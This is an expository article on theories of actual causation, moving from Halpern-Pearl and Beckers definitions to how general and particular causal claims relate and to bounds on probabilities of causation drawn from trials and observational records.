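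In the bottle example, we can delete the arrow from BH to BS. The equation for BS then gives 1 if Suzy's rock hits and either 0 or 1 if it does not. Had Suzy not thrown, the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. The only other arrow we can delete is the one from BT to BH. Deleting either arrow breaks the only path from Billy's throw to the bottle, so his throw is never a cause. The definition also avoids the mistake about Suzy's failure to throw.

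Beckers argues that dependence in a simplified model matters because we learn models from limited evidence and can seldom be sure that they are complete. If an outcome depends on an event, there must be a causal path from the event to the outcome, so other people can learn something about the structure of the model from a claim of actual causation. This gives the definition a purpose beyond matching intuitions. However, the word "might" makes the definition weak, because a one-in-a-million chance that the bottle would have survived counts as much as an even chance.

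In *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2024) begins to add probabilities but calls this work "far from concluded". Others dispute his treatment of counterfactuals. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) uses essentially the same models but evaluates them by a different rule, and argues that only this rule preserves the predictive power of causal statements. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) expresses doubt that Beckers's models can represent everything that matters when agents act over time, and instead uses a logic of actions and their results.

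### Definitions without structural equations

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, keep the idea behind the 2015 version but drop the equations. On their definition, A is a cause of B under three conditions:

- A and B are both true.
- There is some true statement C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false.
- A contains nothing superfluous.

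For Suzy's throw, C is the statement that Billy's rock did not hit. The definition works with any theory of counterfactuals, including Lewis's theory of similar worlds. It also covers causes that the Halpern-Pearl definitions cannot express, such as a person's belief that a vaccine is effective, or a disjunction like "either this or that happened".

Halpern and Pass prove that their definition agrees with the 2015 version if we choose the permitted statements C in the right way, but the two can differ with other choices. Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and it explodes. Under the 2015 version, his running away was a cause, because he could have entered a code that would have stopped the explosion. If C can only be a combination of simple facts, the new definition depends on what he *would* have entered, so running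 away was a cause if he knew the code, but not if he would have guessed wrong. This seems better for a 100-digit code, though Halpern and Pass think the 2015 verdict is arguably right for a one-digit code.

The definition also permits *backtracking*, where supposing that an event did not happen changes what led up to it. If the most similar world in which Billy doesn't throw is one where Suzy doesn't throw either, the bottle is whole in that world, so Billy's throw becomes a cause. We can prevent this by including the actual context in C. The statements we permit therefore affect what counts as a cause as much as the choice of variables does in a structural model. If we permit every "or" statement, every true statement becomes a cause of every other true statement.

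### Whether the framework can support a definition

*Counterfactual Spaces* gives a more general reason for the lack of agreement. The Halpern-Pearl definitions and Beckers's 2021 definition all assume that the actual and imagined worlds share the same context, and that the same equations describe both observations and the results of interventions. The definitions have no basis where these assumptions fail. The paper argues that the question of what caused an observed outcome is ill-posed without some assumption linking observations to interventions.

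In its example, students may attend a revision class before an exam, and attending affects their results. But if somebody guarantees them all a pass, none attend, so fixing the result also affects attendance. No acyclic structural model can contain both effects. The ordinary records contain no information about how students behave when a pass is guaranteed.

One could reply that the announcement of a guaranteed pass is a separate event before the class, and that a model with a variable for it would need no cycle. Even if a cycle is needed, the example shows only that the definitions do not apply everywhere. It gives no reason to doubt what they imply about the bottle, where both assumptions hold.

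The other argument in *Counterfactual Spaces* does apply to the bottle. The paper's framework can define a *conditional causal effect*, which compares what would happen under different interventions, given what we observed. We can use it to work out what would have happened if we had intervened in this situation, but not to identify what the cause was. Like the but-for test, it leaves open who broke the bottle. The paper proposes no definition of actual causation that would settle this.

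### Can examples settle the matter?

Clark Glymour and eight co-authors argued in 2010 that philosophers could not reach a correct theory of actual causation by their usual method, which was to generalize from their intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible cases, most of them with very few variables. They did not deny that a correct theory was possible. The number of possible cases does grow quickly, since a yes-or-no outcome can have 16 different equations with two yes-or-no inputs and 65,536 with four. Glymour and his co-authors also saw no reason to treat philosophers' judgements about these cases as authoritative, and found little psychological research on whether other people shared them.

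Beckers agrees that there are "too many examples and even more intuitions", so he starts from sufficiency in one paper and from the purpose of causal claims in another. He still uses examples, though. In 2021 he compared his definitions with the Halpern-Pearl ones mainly on Halpern and Pearl's own cases, using their judgements rather than his own, and checked whether each definition treated six similar stories consistently. In 2025 he still required a definition to give defensible verdicts on the cases in the literature. This requirement seems hard to avoid, since a definition that identified Billy as the cause would not capture what we mean by "cause". *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026), which defines causes for systems that change continuously, also acknowledges that nobody can demonstrate that such a definition is intuitively sound, except perhaps through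 examples.

Rosenberg and Glymour suggest that some examples are better evidence than others. When a machine of known design gives the wrong output, there is a fact about which component failed and which repair would work. Suppose component X is stuck at 1, which forces component Y and the output Z to 1. Replacing X fixes the machine and replacing Y does not, so the 2015 version correctly identifies X alone as a cause. But the gang example has the same equations, and there it seemed intolerable to count X alone as a cause.

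Enno Fischer argues that we need more than one concept of actual causation. Roughly, *total* causes change whether the outcome happens, *path-changing* causes change how it comes about, and *contributing* causes contribute to it along some path. He argues that these distinctions explain people's judgements in several troublesome cases, and that agents who want to use causal knowledge are better off with all three concepts. The mechanic needs a total cause, because only changing a total cause will change the output. A court trying the follower is more interested in whether he contributed.

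This accounts for the machine and the gang, but we still need to define when an event contributes to an outcome, and the counting machine and the two-handed throw are problems for that concept. In applied work, people can sometimes postpone choosing a definition. For example, *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) adapts all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition to fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to show how component failures combine into a system failure.

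## How general and particular causal claims come apart, and which is more basic

Under any of these definitions, we cannot tell from an action's average effect whether the action caused the outcome on a given occasion. When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, Suzy's rock breaks it, even though Billy's throw has the larger average effect.

An action can have an average effect of zero even if it causes the outcome every time it is performed. Suppose Billy throws every afternoon. The bottle then breaks whether or not Suzy throws, so her average effect is zero. But her rock arrives first, so she breaks the bottle every time she throws.

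### A harmful drug that saves lives

The average can also have the wrong sign. Suppose that patients with some illness fall into four groups, according to what would happen to them with and without a drug:

| Group | Share of patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by the drug | 30% | Survive | Die |
| Killed by the drug | 40% | Die | Survive |
| Survive either way | 15% | Survive | Survive |
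| Die either way | 15% | Die | Die |
| Total surviving | | 45% | 55% |

The drug's average effect on survival is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. Yet of every 45 treated patients who survive, 30 would have died without the drug. For these 30, taking the drug was a but-for cause of survival, so it was an actual cause under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition.

A doctor who can't tell which group a new patient belongs to should not prescribe this drug. But a patient who has already taken it and survived has two chances in three of owing it her life. (A trial would show the two survival rates, but not the four groups behind them.)

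Two thirds is only the minimum share of treated survivors whose survival the drug caused. Some of the patients who survive either way may be like the bottle when both people throw. If the drug clears a patient's infection on the second day, and her immune system would have cleared it on the fifth, then the drug cured her even though she would have lived without it. Depending on how many such patients there are, the drug caused the survival of anything from two thirds of treated survivors to all of them, and the table would be the same in every case.

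### Causes that make their effects less likely

Hitchcock (1995), in *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall*, retells a story by the statistician I. J. Good. Moriarty stands on a cliff above Sherlock Holmes, about to push a carefully aimed boulder that has a 90% chance of killing him. Watson can't see where Holmes is, so he can't be sure of missing him, but he thinks a push in a random direction is safer than Moriarty's. He gets to the boulder first and pushes it, which lowers Holmes's chance of dying to 10%, but the boulder crushes Holmes anyway.

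Over many repetitions, pushing as Watson did would lower the death rate from 0.9 to 0.1, an average effect of −0.8. But in this case his push killed Holmes. The push also counts as a cause of the death under the 2015 Halpern-Pearl test, because Holmes lives if we remove the push while holding fixed that Moriarty did not push the boulder.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Billy plans to throw only if Suzy doesn't, but there is a 10% chance that he fails to follow his plan. When they throw, Billy hits the bottle 90% of the time and Suzy hits it 50% of the time. If Suzy doesn't throw, the chance that the bottle breaks is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If she does, the chance is only 54.5%, including the chance that Billy throws too. On this occasion, Suzy throws, Billy doesn't, and her rock breaks the bottle.

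Luke Fenton-Glynn's probabilistic definition of actual causation handles this case by holding Billy's behaviour fixed. Given that he did not throw, her throw raised the chance of the bottle breaking from 1% (the chance that something else would break it) to 50%.

Other particular causes seem to have no matching general claim. In an example by Deborah Rosen, a golfer hits a ball into a tree, and it rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused the hole-in-one, but hitting balls into trees does not cause holes-in-one. The philosopher Michael Scriven describes someone who reaches for his cigarettes, knocks over a bottle of ink and stains the carpet. His reaching for the cigarettes caused the stain, even though reaching for cigarettes does not generally stain carpets.

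### General claims as generalisations

Philosophers disagree about how the two kinds of claim are related. David Lewis and Daniel Hausman both treat general causal claims as generalisations about particular ones. Hausman (2005) maintains in *Causal Relata* that causal relations hold between particular events because, as he says in *Causal Generalizations and Agency*, only events can be causes or effects. Smoking in general is not an event, so if smoking causes cancer, that must be true because of what individual people's smoking does to them.

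It is hard to say what kind of generalisation this would be. Hitchcock goes through the obvious candidates:

- Everyone's smoking gives them lung cancer. This is false, since many people do not smoke.
- Every smoker's smoking gives them lung cancer. This is also false.
- Somebody's smoking gives them lung cancer. This is true, but it is too weak. The runner Jim Fixx's last run killed him, and we do not conclude that jogging causes death.

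A better candidate is the loose generalisation that linguists call a generic. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true although most mosquitoes do not carry it. Similarly, "smoking causes lung cancer" could be true even if most smokers never get it.

Ellery Eells objected that some general claims have no instances. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, but nobody has ever done it, so there are no particular deaths to generalise about. Hitchcock thinks the problem is systematic. If David's smoking caused his cancer, it follows that David smoked and got cancer, but "smoking causes cancer" does not imply that anyone has done either. He would expect the general claim to imply something like this if it were a generalisation about cases like David's, though he does not consider the argument conclusive.

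Hausman does not accept Eells's objection. A view like his can answer it if the generalisation covers possible cases as well as actual ones, so that the claim about plutonium means that anyone who drank a quart would die of it. But then no actual death makes the claim true. It is presumably true because of how plutonium affects the human body, which is a general fact, so someone who set out to explain general claims by particular ones would still be relying on general facts.

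The view has a further problem if the general claim is about an average effect. Imagine two towns where Suzy throws every afternoon and breaks a bottle each time. In the first town Billy never throws, and the average effect of her throwing is 1. In the second he always throws just after her, and the average effect is 0. Suzy's throws caused every breakage in both towns, so we could not work out the average effect from a complete list of what caused each bottle to break.

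An average effect is still an average of particular facts, the differences her throw makes on each afternoon. Lewis and Hausman's idea therefore suits average effects better if the particular facts are these differences rather than facts about which event was the cause.

### Particular claims as instances of laws

Hume, Mill, Carl Hempel and Donald Davidson took the opposite view, that one event causes another partly because a general regularity or law covers them both. On the simplest version that Hitchcock considers, David's smoking caused his lung cancer if he smoked, he got lung cancer, and smoking causes lung cancer. This version explains why the particular claim implies that both events happened. But it also implies that David's smoking caused his cancer even if asbestos caused it instead.

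The golf ball case poses the opposite problem, because there is a particular cause but no law that balls hit into trees go into holes. Davidson replied to such cases that a law need only cover the events under some description, which may not be the one we use. Perhaps every ball hit toward this branch at exactly this speed and angle, in this wind, ends up in the hole. We can know that hitting the tree caused the hole-in-one without knowing that law.

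Elizabeth Anscombe objected that Davidson gave no reason to believe that there must always be such a law. If some events happen by chance, there may be no exceptionless law to find. One can appeal to statistical laws instead, but Watson's push is a difficult case for them, because pushes like his make deaths like Holmes's less common.

The finest possible description of a case in a structural model is its whole context. Among cases that share a context, the average effect of an action is the difference it makes in that context. If the golf ball would have missed the hole without hitting the tree, this difference is 1. The general claim about such shots then agrees with the particular one, so Davidson's reply works for the golf ball.

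This does not work for the bottle, because when both people throw, the difference is 0 for both Suzy's throw and Billy's, however much detail we add. A law about what follows each throw does not distinguish them either. Whenever Billy throws with perfect aim, the bottle ends up broken, so the law applies to his throw as well as hers.

A defender of laws could require a law for each step, from the throw to the hit and from the hit to the breaking. Suzy's throw meets this requirement and Billy's doesn't, because his rock never hit the bottle. Beckers's definition in terms of chains of sufficient conditions works in much the same way. But this approach needs laws about each step, which are more detailed than the general claim that throwing rocks at bottles breaks them.

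### Two concepts of cause

Eells concluded that neither kind of claim reduces to the other. He gave a separate theory of each and thought that "very little (if anything)" about either follows from the other. Elliott Sober takes a similar position in Sober and Papineau's *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*.

One of Sober's arguments compares two improbable outcomes. In the first, a squirrel kicks a golf ball that is rolling towards the cup, which lowers its chance of going in, but the ball ricochets and drops in anyway. In the second, which comes from Nancy Cartwright, someone sprays a healthy plant with a defoliant, which lowers its chance of surviving, but the plant survives. We say that the kick caused the ball to go in, but not that the spraying caused the plant to survive, even though both acts made the outcome less likely. Sober takes this to suggest that probabilities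 alone cannot define particular causation. He allows that a closer look might reveal a relevant difference in the probabilities, but he doubts it.

The two cases do differ in a structural model, because it represents the separate routes to an outcome. The kick takes the ball off one route into the cup and puts it on another. If we hold fixed that the ball left its original line and remove the kick, the ball does not go in. The defoliant does not help the plant survive by any route, so there is nothing similar to hold fixed, and the spraying is not a cause of the plant's survival.

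Hitchcock rejects the idea that there are two species of causation. He points out that a causal claim usually depends on an alternative that we often leave unstated. Smoking a pack a day raises the risk of lung cancer compared with not smoking, but lowers it compared with smoking two packs. The same point seems to explain the Watson case, since Watson's push lowered Holmes's chance of dying compared with letting Moriarty push, but raised it compared with nobody pushing. We can then say both that such pushes prevent deaths and that this one caused a death, without giving "cause" two meanings.

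This weakens the argument from Watson, but it does not help with the bottle case. Suzy's throw and Billy's each make it certain that the bottle will break, compared with nobody throwing, and neither makes any difference compared with only the other person throwing. The two throws are alike whichever alternative we choose, but only Suzy's broke the bottle.

Eells still seems to understate how much general and particular causal claims imply about each other. Under the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, an event can be an actual cause only if a chain of equations leads from it to the outcome. A single case of actual causation can therefore show that one variable influences another, but not the size or sign of the average effect. If no such chain exists, we can rule out actual causation in every case.

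Sober also thinks that general facts can be evidence about particular cases. Suppose Harry smoked and then had a heart attack. Under Sober's "Connecting Principle", the more smoking raises the risk of heart attacks, the more support there is for the hypothesis that Harry's smoking caused his. Sober measures that increase in risk by the average effect of smoking among people who share everything we know about Harry, such as his age and diet.

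On this view, what happens to other smokers is evidence about whether Harry's smoking caused his heart attack, but it is not part of what makes that claim true. Delbianco and colleagues take the same position about individual effects. They agree with the philosopher Tudor Baetu that we need to compare populations to learn about singular causes, but they call the population "epistemic scaffolding".

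### What the equations describe

We can derive both general and particular causal claims from the equations of a structural model, so we do not have to derive either kind from the other. If anything is more basic, it is the equations, so it matters whether they describe one system or a kind of system.

General and particular causal claims use the same notation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of actual causation, including those of Hitchcock, Peter Menzies, and Halpern and Pearl, almost always take a model to describe a single system. Hitchcock suggests that such a model is correct if a certain set of counterfactuals is true of that system. In the bottle example, one of these counterfactuals is that Billy's rock would have hit the bottle if he had thrown it and Suzy's had not hit. Woodward's definition of influence, by contrast, is about kinds of variable.

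The choice affects whether the equation BH = BT and not SH is correct. The equation is true of any afternoon when Suzy's rock would arrive first, but not of Tuesday if Billy stands closer to the bottle that day. It holds for every afternoon in the running example only because Suzy's rock always arrives first in the story when both throw. It would be wrong as a general claim about people throwing rocks at bottles.

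Gebharter and Hüttemann (2023), in *Causal Bayes Nets and Token-Causation*, try to build the general structure out of particular causes. A causal Bayes net is a causal graph with a probability distribution over its variables. To construct one, they consider every system of a certain kind that the laws of nature allow, such as all the ways in which two people could throw stones at a vase. They proceed in two steps:

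1. Count X as a general cause of Y if some value of X causes some value of Y in at least one of these systems.
2. Use the frequencies across all the systems to work out which causes are direct. The direct causes of Y are the smallest set that makes its other causes irrelevant to its probability.

The resulting graph usually does not depend on which theory of particular causation we start from. When both people throw and Suzy's stone arrives first, a simple counterfactual theory implies that neither throw broke the vase, while a theory based on the transfer of energy or momentum implies that Suzy's did. But both theories imply that a person who throws alone breaks the vase, and one such case for each throw is enough to give it an arrow to the vase.

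This supports Lewis and Hausman up to a point, but facts about particular causes do not determine the graph by themselves. Gebharter and Hüttemann must also make assumptions about how often the variables take various values. Suppose the drug saved 30% of patients and killed 30%, instead of 40%. Its average effect would be zero, and treated and untreated patients would survive equally often. Unless the model included a variable that distinguished the patients the drug saves from those it kills, the second step would omit the arrow from the drug to survival, even though the drug determines whether 60% of patients live or die. Gebharter and Hüttemann exclude such cases by assumption.

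The same abstraction makes it difficult to infer particular causes from the general structure. Suzy's stone may arrive first, Billy's may, or they may arrive together. All three cases have the same graph and the same equation, in which the vase breaks if either person throws. No test that uses only the graph, the equation and the values of the three variables can identify the causes correctly in all three. Gebharter and Hüttemann conclude that a definition of actual causation can succeed only if someone adds details that the general structure leaves out.

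Halpern could accept most of this, because the variables SH and BH supply such details. But then the model used to identify Suzy as the cause already includes the fact that her rock gets there first, so it is not a general model of throwing things at bottles.

Delbianco and colleagues think structural models mix the general and particular levels because, in their reading, the equations describe everyone in a population while an intervention acts on one system. To keep the individual in view, they translate causal graphs into *Petri nets*, diagrams in which counters sit in places and a transition can fire when each of its input places holds a counter. In their version, a counter in a variable's place means the variable is 1. Each minimal combination of causes that can produce an effect has its own transition, which puts a counter in the effect's place when it fires. An individual is one arrangement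 of counters, and each counter has a history of the firings that produced it.

Such a history could record who broke the bottle. In a net for the three-variable model, one transition leads from Suzy's throw to the broken bottle and another from Billy's. If Suzy's transition fires first, her throw is in the history of the breakage. But when both throw, both transitions can fire, and the net doesn't determine which fires first.

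The five-variable model does determine this, but the translation does not cover it. Delbianco and colleagues require that adding an active cause never makes an effect impossible, but Suzy's rock hitting the bottle makes it impossible for Billy's to hit. They leave such mechanisms as an open problem.

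## What population data can say about a single case

Researchers who study medicines or pollutants rarely know all the equations or the context of a particular case. They have data on a population, and even perfect data can leave open whether an exposure made any difference to one person in it.

Two small models show why. A researcher tosses a fair coin to decide whether each patient gets a pill. X is 1 for patients who get the pill and 0 for the rest, and Y is 1 for patients who recover and 0 for the rest. U is an unobservable feature of the patient that is independent of X and equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the *inert* model, Y = U, so the pill has no effect. In the *reversing* model, Y is 1 exactly when X and U differ, so the pill cures patients with U = 0 and prevents recovery in those with U = 1.

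| X (pill) | U | Y in the inert model | Y in the reversing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. In both models, half of the patients recover with the pill and half recover without it, so its average effect is zero. No experiment on X and Y, however large, can distinguish the models, because they imply the same frequencies under every intervention.

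Suppose a patient got the pill and recovered. If the inert model is right, her U is 1 and she would have recovered without the pill. If the reversing model is right, her U is 0 and she would have stayed ill without it. The trial gives no reason to prefer either answer, so it can't settle whether the pill made a difference to her recovery.

### Pearl's hierarchy

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, study a ranking of causal questions that Pearl introduced. It has three layers:

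- Association, or seeing: how likely is a disease, given a symptom?
- Intervention, or doing: if I take aspirin, will my headache go away?
- Counterfactuals, or imagining: was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

The inert and reversing models agree on the first two layers and disagree on the third. Such disagreement is typical. Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem that data from one layer almost never determine the answers at a higher one.

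*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives the formal statement. For a given model, a higher layer *collapses* to a lower one if every model that matches the given model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher layer. The models for which this happens have measure zero, which means roughly that a model drawn at random from all models has zero probability of being one of them.

The third layer can still collapse to the second. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points out that this happens in a fully deterministic model, where only one context is possible. Every patient then responds in the same way, so a trial shows how each would have fared under the other treatment. Without further assumptions, passive observation never determines the results of every intervention, so the second layer never collapses to the first.

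*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) restates the layers in terms of Y_1 and Y_0, a person's outcomes with and without the exposure. A trial gives the distribution of each separately. The question about the patient who recovered depends on the joint distribution of Y_1 and Y_0, and nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person.

Musio and Dawid (2023), in *Individual Causation with Biased Data*, hold that we need counterfactuals only for questions about the causes of effects. Sven, who is 20, is deciding whether to have a Covid vaccine, and ordinary statistics can answer his question. With the vaccine, his risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is about 3 in 10,000. Anders, also 20, had the vaccine and developed myocarditis, so his question is about the cause of an effect: did the vaccine cause his illness? From the same data, Musio and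 Dawid estimate the probability that it did at 0.97 or more.

Bareinboim and colleagues cite Dawid's 2000 paper in listing him among those who doubt that the third layer is meaningful. Dawid and Musio still describe counterfactuals as "murky philosophical waters", but they use them in Anders's case because a court would apply the but-for test, which is counterfactual.

### Three probabilities of causation

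Pearl defined three probabilities for such questions in 1999, and Tian and Pearl (2013) worked out in *Probabilities of Causation* what different kinds of data imply about them. X = 1 means that a person had the exposure, and Y = 1 means that the outcome occurred.

- The *probability of necessity* (PN) is P(Y_0 = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Among people who had both the exposure and the outcome, it is the share who would have avoided the outcome without the exposure.
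- The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Among people who had neither, it is the share who would have had the outcome with the exposure.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) is P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0). It is the share of the whole population who would have the outcome with the exposure and not without it.

A court hearing Anders's case would want PN. A regulator might want PS, to learn how dangerous an exposure would be for healthy, unexposed people. A health authority with too little vaccine would want PNS, to help find the people who would survive with the vaccine and die without it.

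The three are connected, because everyone whom the exposure would affect in this way either had both the exposure and the outcome or had neither:

PNS = P(X=1, Y=1) × PN + P(X=0, Y=0) × PS

PN is the probability of but-for causation, so it does not count cases of preemption, such as Suzy's throw when Billy throws too.

### Bounds from a randomized trial

In *Bounding Causes of Effects With Mediators*, Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2022) ask how probable it is that a schoolgirl called Ann, who took a medicine and recovered, recovered because of it. In a trial, two thirds of the children who took the medicine recovered, compared with one third of those who did not.

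A child can respond in four ways. Let h be the share of children the medicine helps, k the share it harms, a the share who recover either way, and n the share who stay ill either way. Those who recover with the medicine are the children it helps and those who recover either way, so h + a = 2/3. Those who recover without it are the children it harms and those who recover either way, so k + a = 1/3.

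Subtracting the second equation from the first gives h = k + 1/3. So h is at least 1/3, because k cannot be negative, and at most 2/3, because a cannot be negative. PN is the share of recoveries among treated children that the medicine caused, h/(h + a), so it lies between (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2 and (2/3)/(2/3) = 1.

| Response | Share when PN = 1/2 | Share when PN = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helped (h) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
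| Harmed (k) | 0 | 1/3 |
| Recovers either way (a) | 1/3 | 0 |
| Stays ill either way (n) | 1/3 | 0 |
| Recovers with the medicine | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Recovers without it | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Both columns fit the trial results exactly, as does any mixture of them. If the medicine harms nobody, Ann had an even chance of recovering without it, but if it harms a third of children, it certainly cured her. Evidence that the medicine harms some children would therefore make it more likely that it cured Ann.

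The same argument gives bounds for any trial. Let RR be the *risk ratio*, P(Y=1 | X=1) / P(Y=1 | X=0). Then:

- PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, or 0 if that is negative.
- PN is at most P(Y=0 | X=0) / P(Y=1 | X=1), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

Ann's risk ratio is 2, so her lower bound is 1/2. Anders's lower bound of 0.97 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 33. His illness was very rare even among vaccinated people, so the vaccine was unlikely to harm him. But it was about 33 times as common among them as among unvaccinated people, so given that he was vaccinated and fell ill, the vaccine very likely caused his illness. In the inert and reversing models, the risk ratio is 1 and the bounds are 0 and 1.

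The two bounds are sometimes equal. PN is 1 if nobody recovers without the medicine, and it equals the average causal effect if everybody recovers with it. Suzy's throws are an example of the second case, since the bottle always breaks when she throws.

All of this assumes no confounding. Ann must have been in the trial herself, or the children who take the medicine must otherwise be like those who don't. Tian and Pearl show that if she chose the medicine, the trial alone does not constrain her PN at all, because the children who choose the medicine might all be ones who would have recovered anyway, or all ones whom it helps.

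### Combining a trial with records of what people chose

Records of people who made their own choices do not constrain PN either, unless we assume no confounding. But combining the two sources can constrain PN even when neither does so alone. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an imaginary lawsuit over Mr A, who chose to take a drug and died. The figures are deaths per 1,000 people, and half of the population chose the drug.

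| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | 16 | 14 |
| People who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

The manufacturer points to the trial, where the drug barely raised the death rate. If we treated Mr A as a member of the trial, the lower bound on PN would be only 1 − 14/16 = 0.125.

In a group of 2,000 people from the population, 1,000 chose the drug and 1,000 avoided it. According to the trial, 14 in 1,000 people would die if nobody took the drug, or 28 of the 2,000. Among those who avoided it, 28 died. They account for all the deaths that would have happened without the drug, so nobody who chose it would have died without it. The two people who took it and died must therefore both have died because of it, so PN is 1 and the plaintiff is right.

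For the general bounds, the trial gives the share of the population who would have had the outcome without the exposure. Subtracting the unexposed people who did have the outcome leaves the exposed people who would have had it anyway. Some or all of these may be among the exposed people who actually had it, which gives the following bounds:

- PN is at least [P(Y=1) − P(Y_0=1)] / P(X=1, Y=1), or 0 if that is negative.
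- PN is at most [P(Y_0=0) − P(X=0, Y=0)] / P(X=1, Y=1), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

P(Y_0=1) and P(Y_0=0) come from the trial, and the other probabilities come from the records. For Mr A, the lower bound is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1.

We get the bounds on PS by swapping exposed with unexposed and death with survival. They apply to Tian and Pearl's Mr B, who avoided the drug, survived, and now wants to start taking it. His risk of dying if he takes it is PS, which the bounds put between 0.2% and 3.1%. The death rate was 0.2% among people who chose the drug and 1.6% among those who took it in the trial, but neither rate is his risk, because neither study examined the drug's effect on people who had avoided it and survived.

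For PNS, a trial alone gives a lower bound of P(Y_1=1) − P(Y_0=1), or 0 if that is negative, and an upper bound equal to the smaller of P(Y_1=1) and P(Y_0=0). Adding records can tighten both:

| Lower bound: the largest of | Upper bound: the smallest of |
|---|---|
| 0 | P(Y_1=1) |
| P(Y_1=1) − P(Y_0=1) | P(Y_0=0) |
| P(Y=1) − P(Y_0=1) | P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0, Y=0) |
| P(Y_1=1) − P(Y=1) | P(Y_1=1) − P(Y_0=1) + P(X=1, Y=0) + P(X=0, Y=1) |

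The gain can change a decision. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026) describes an example by Mueller and colleagues in which a trial puts the PNS of a vaccine between 20% and 57% for older patients and between 10% and 55% for younger ones. Those ranges overlap too much to decide which group should get the vaccine first. Records could narrow them to 20–40% and 40–55%, which would put the younger patients first.

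Tian and Pearl obtained these bounds by *linear programming*, a method for finding the largest and smallest values of a quantity under linear constraints. The four responses and the two possible choices divide the population into eight groups. The trial and the records fix certain sums of the groups' sizes, and linear programming finds the largest and smallest values of PN, PS and PNS consistent with those sums. The bounds are *sharp*, meaning that no analysis of the same data can narrow them without further assumptions.

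Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the figures for Mr A. The certainty is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If 15 people in 1,000 had died without the drug in the trial, instead of 14, the lower bound on PN would have dropped from 1 to 0 while the upper bound stayed at 1. The subtraction also makes sense only if the records and the trial describe the same population.

### When the exposure never prevents the outcome

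Researchers can get a single value for PN if they assume *monotonicity*, which means that the exposure never prevents the outcome in anyone. For Ann, this means that the medicine never stops a child from recovering, so k is 0. Then a is 1/3, h is 1/3, and PN is exactly 1/2. In general, with no confounding and monotonicity:

PN = [P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0)] / P(Y=1 | X=1) = 1 − 1/RR

The formula follows because, if the exposure never prevents the outcome, everyone who would have the outcome without the exposure would also have it with the exposure. The rate in the unexposed group is then the rate at which exposed people would have had the outcome anyway, and the exposure caused the rest of the exposed group's cases. PN is above one half exactly when the risk ratio is above 2, a threshold that many courts have used.

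Epidemiologists often call 1 − 1/RR the "attributable fraction". Tian and Pearl object to the name, because the quantity is a purely statistical comparison and measures attribution only if both assumptions hold. Without monotonicity it is just the lower bound on PN. With confounding it may not even be that, and it needs a correction:

PN = 1 − 1/RR + [P(Y=1 | X=0) − P(Y_0=1)] / P(X=1, Y=1)

This version still assumes monotonicity and uses the RR from the records. For Mr A, the records give 1 − 28/2 = −13, which is impossible for a probability. The correction adds (0.028 − 0.014)/0.001 = 14, so the sum is 1.

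Monotonicity is hard to verify because it is an assumption about the joint distribution of Y_1 and Y_0. But researchers who have both a trial and records can check one consequence of it. When people choose their own exposure, the outcome must be at least as common as it would be if nobody were exposed, and no more common than if everybody were. Data that break this rule refute monotonicity, provided that the trial and the records come from the same population.

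However, data can pass this check even when monotonicity is false. In the reversing model, half of the patients recover whether everybody, nobody or a random half takes the pill, so the data pass. But the pill prevents half of the patients from recovering, which violates monotonicity. Assuming monotonicity would give a PN of 1 − 1/1 = 0, when the PN in that model is 1.

### Covariates

A *covariate* here is a characteristic that a person has before the exposure, such as age or a genetic marker. Dawid and colleagues show that a covariate can in principle settle Ann's case completely. Suppose that a blood test divides the children as follows:

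| Test result | Share of children | Recover with the medicine | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2/3 | 2/3 | None |
| Negative | 1/3 | 2/3 | All |
| Everyone | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The bottom row matches the original trial. If Ann tests positive, she could not have recovered without the medicine, so PN is 1. If she tests negative, she would have recovered anyway, so PN is 0.

The test helps determine Ann's PN even if she is never tested. Children recover equally often with the medicine whether they test positive or negative, so two thirds of those who take it and recover would test positive. Her PN is therefore exactly 2/3, whereas the trial alone showed only that it was between 1/2 and 1. Dawid and colleagues chose such an extreme split to show what is possible and do not suggest that it is likely.

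In less extreme cases, researchers compute the bounds within each *stratum*, a group of people with the same value of the covariate, and average them with suitable weights. With no confounding, this never widens the original bounds, but it may not narrow them. Deja cites Dawid and Musio's result that stratifying raises the lower bound on PN only if the exposure raises the risk in some strata and lowers it in others. In Ann's example, the medicine helps children who test positive and harms some who test negative, so the lower bound rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

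In real data, stratifying can narrow the bounds only modestly. Deja reports a study by Kuroki and Cai of 192 patients with breast cancer. The bounds on PNS, the share of patients for whom the treatment was both necessary and sufficient, were 0 and 0.237 without strata and 0 and 0.168 with them. The upper bound fell by more than a quarter, but the lower bound stayed at 0, so there may have been no such patients.

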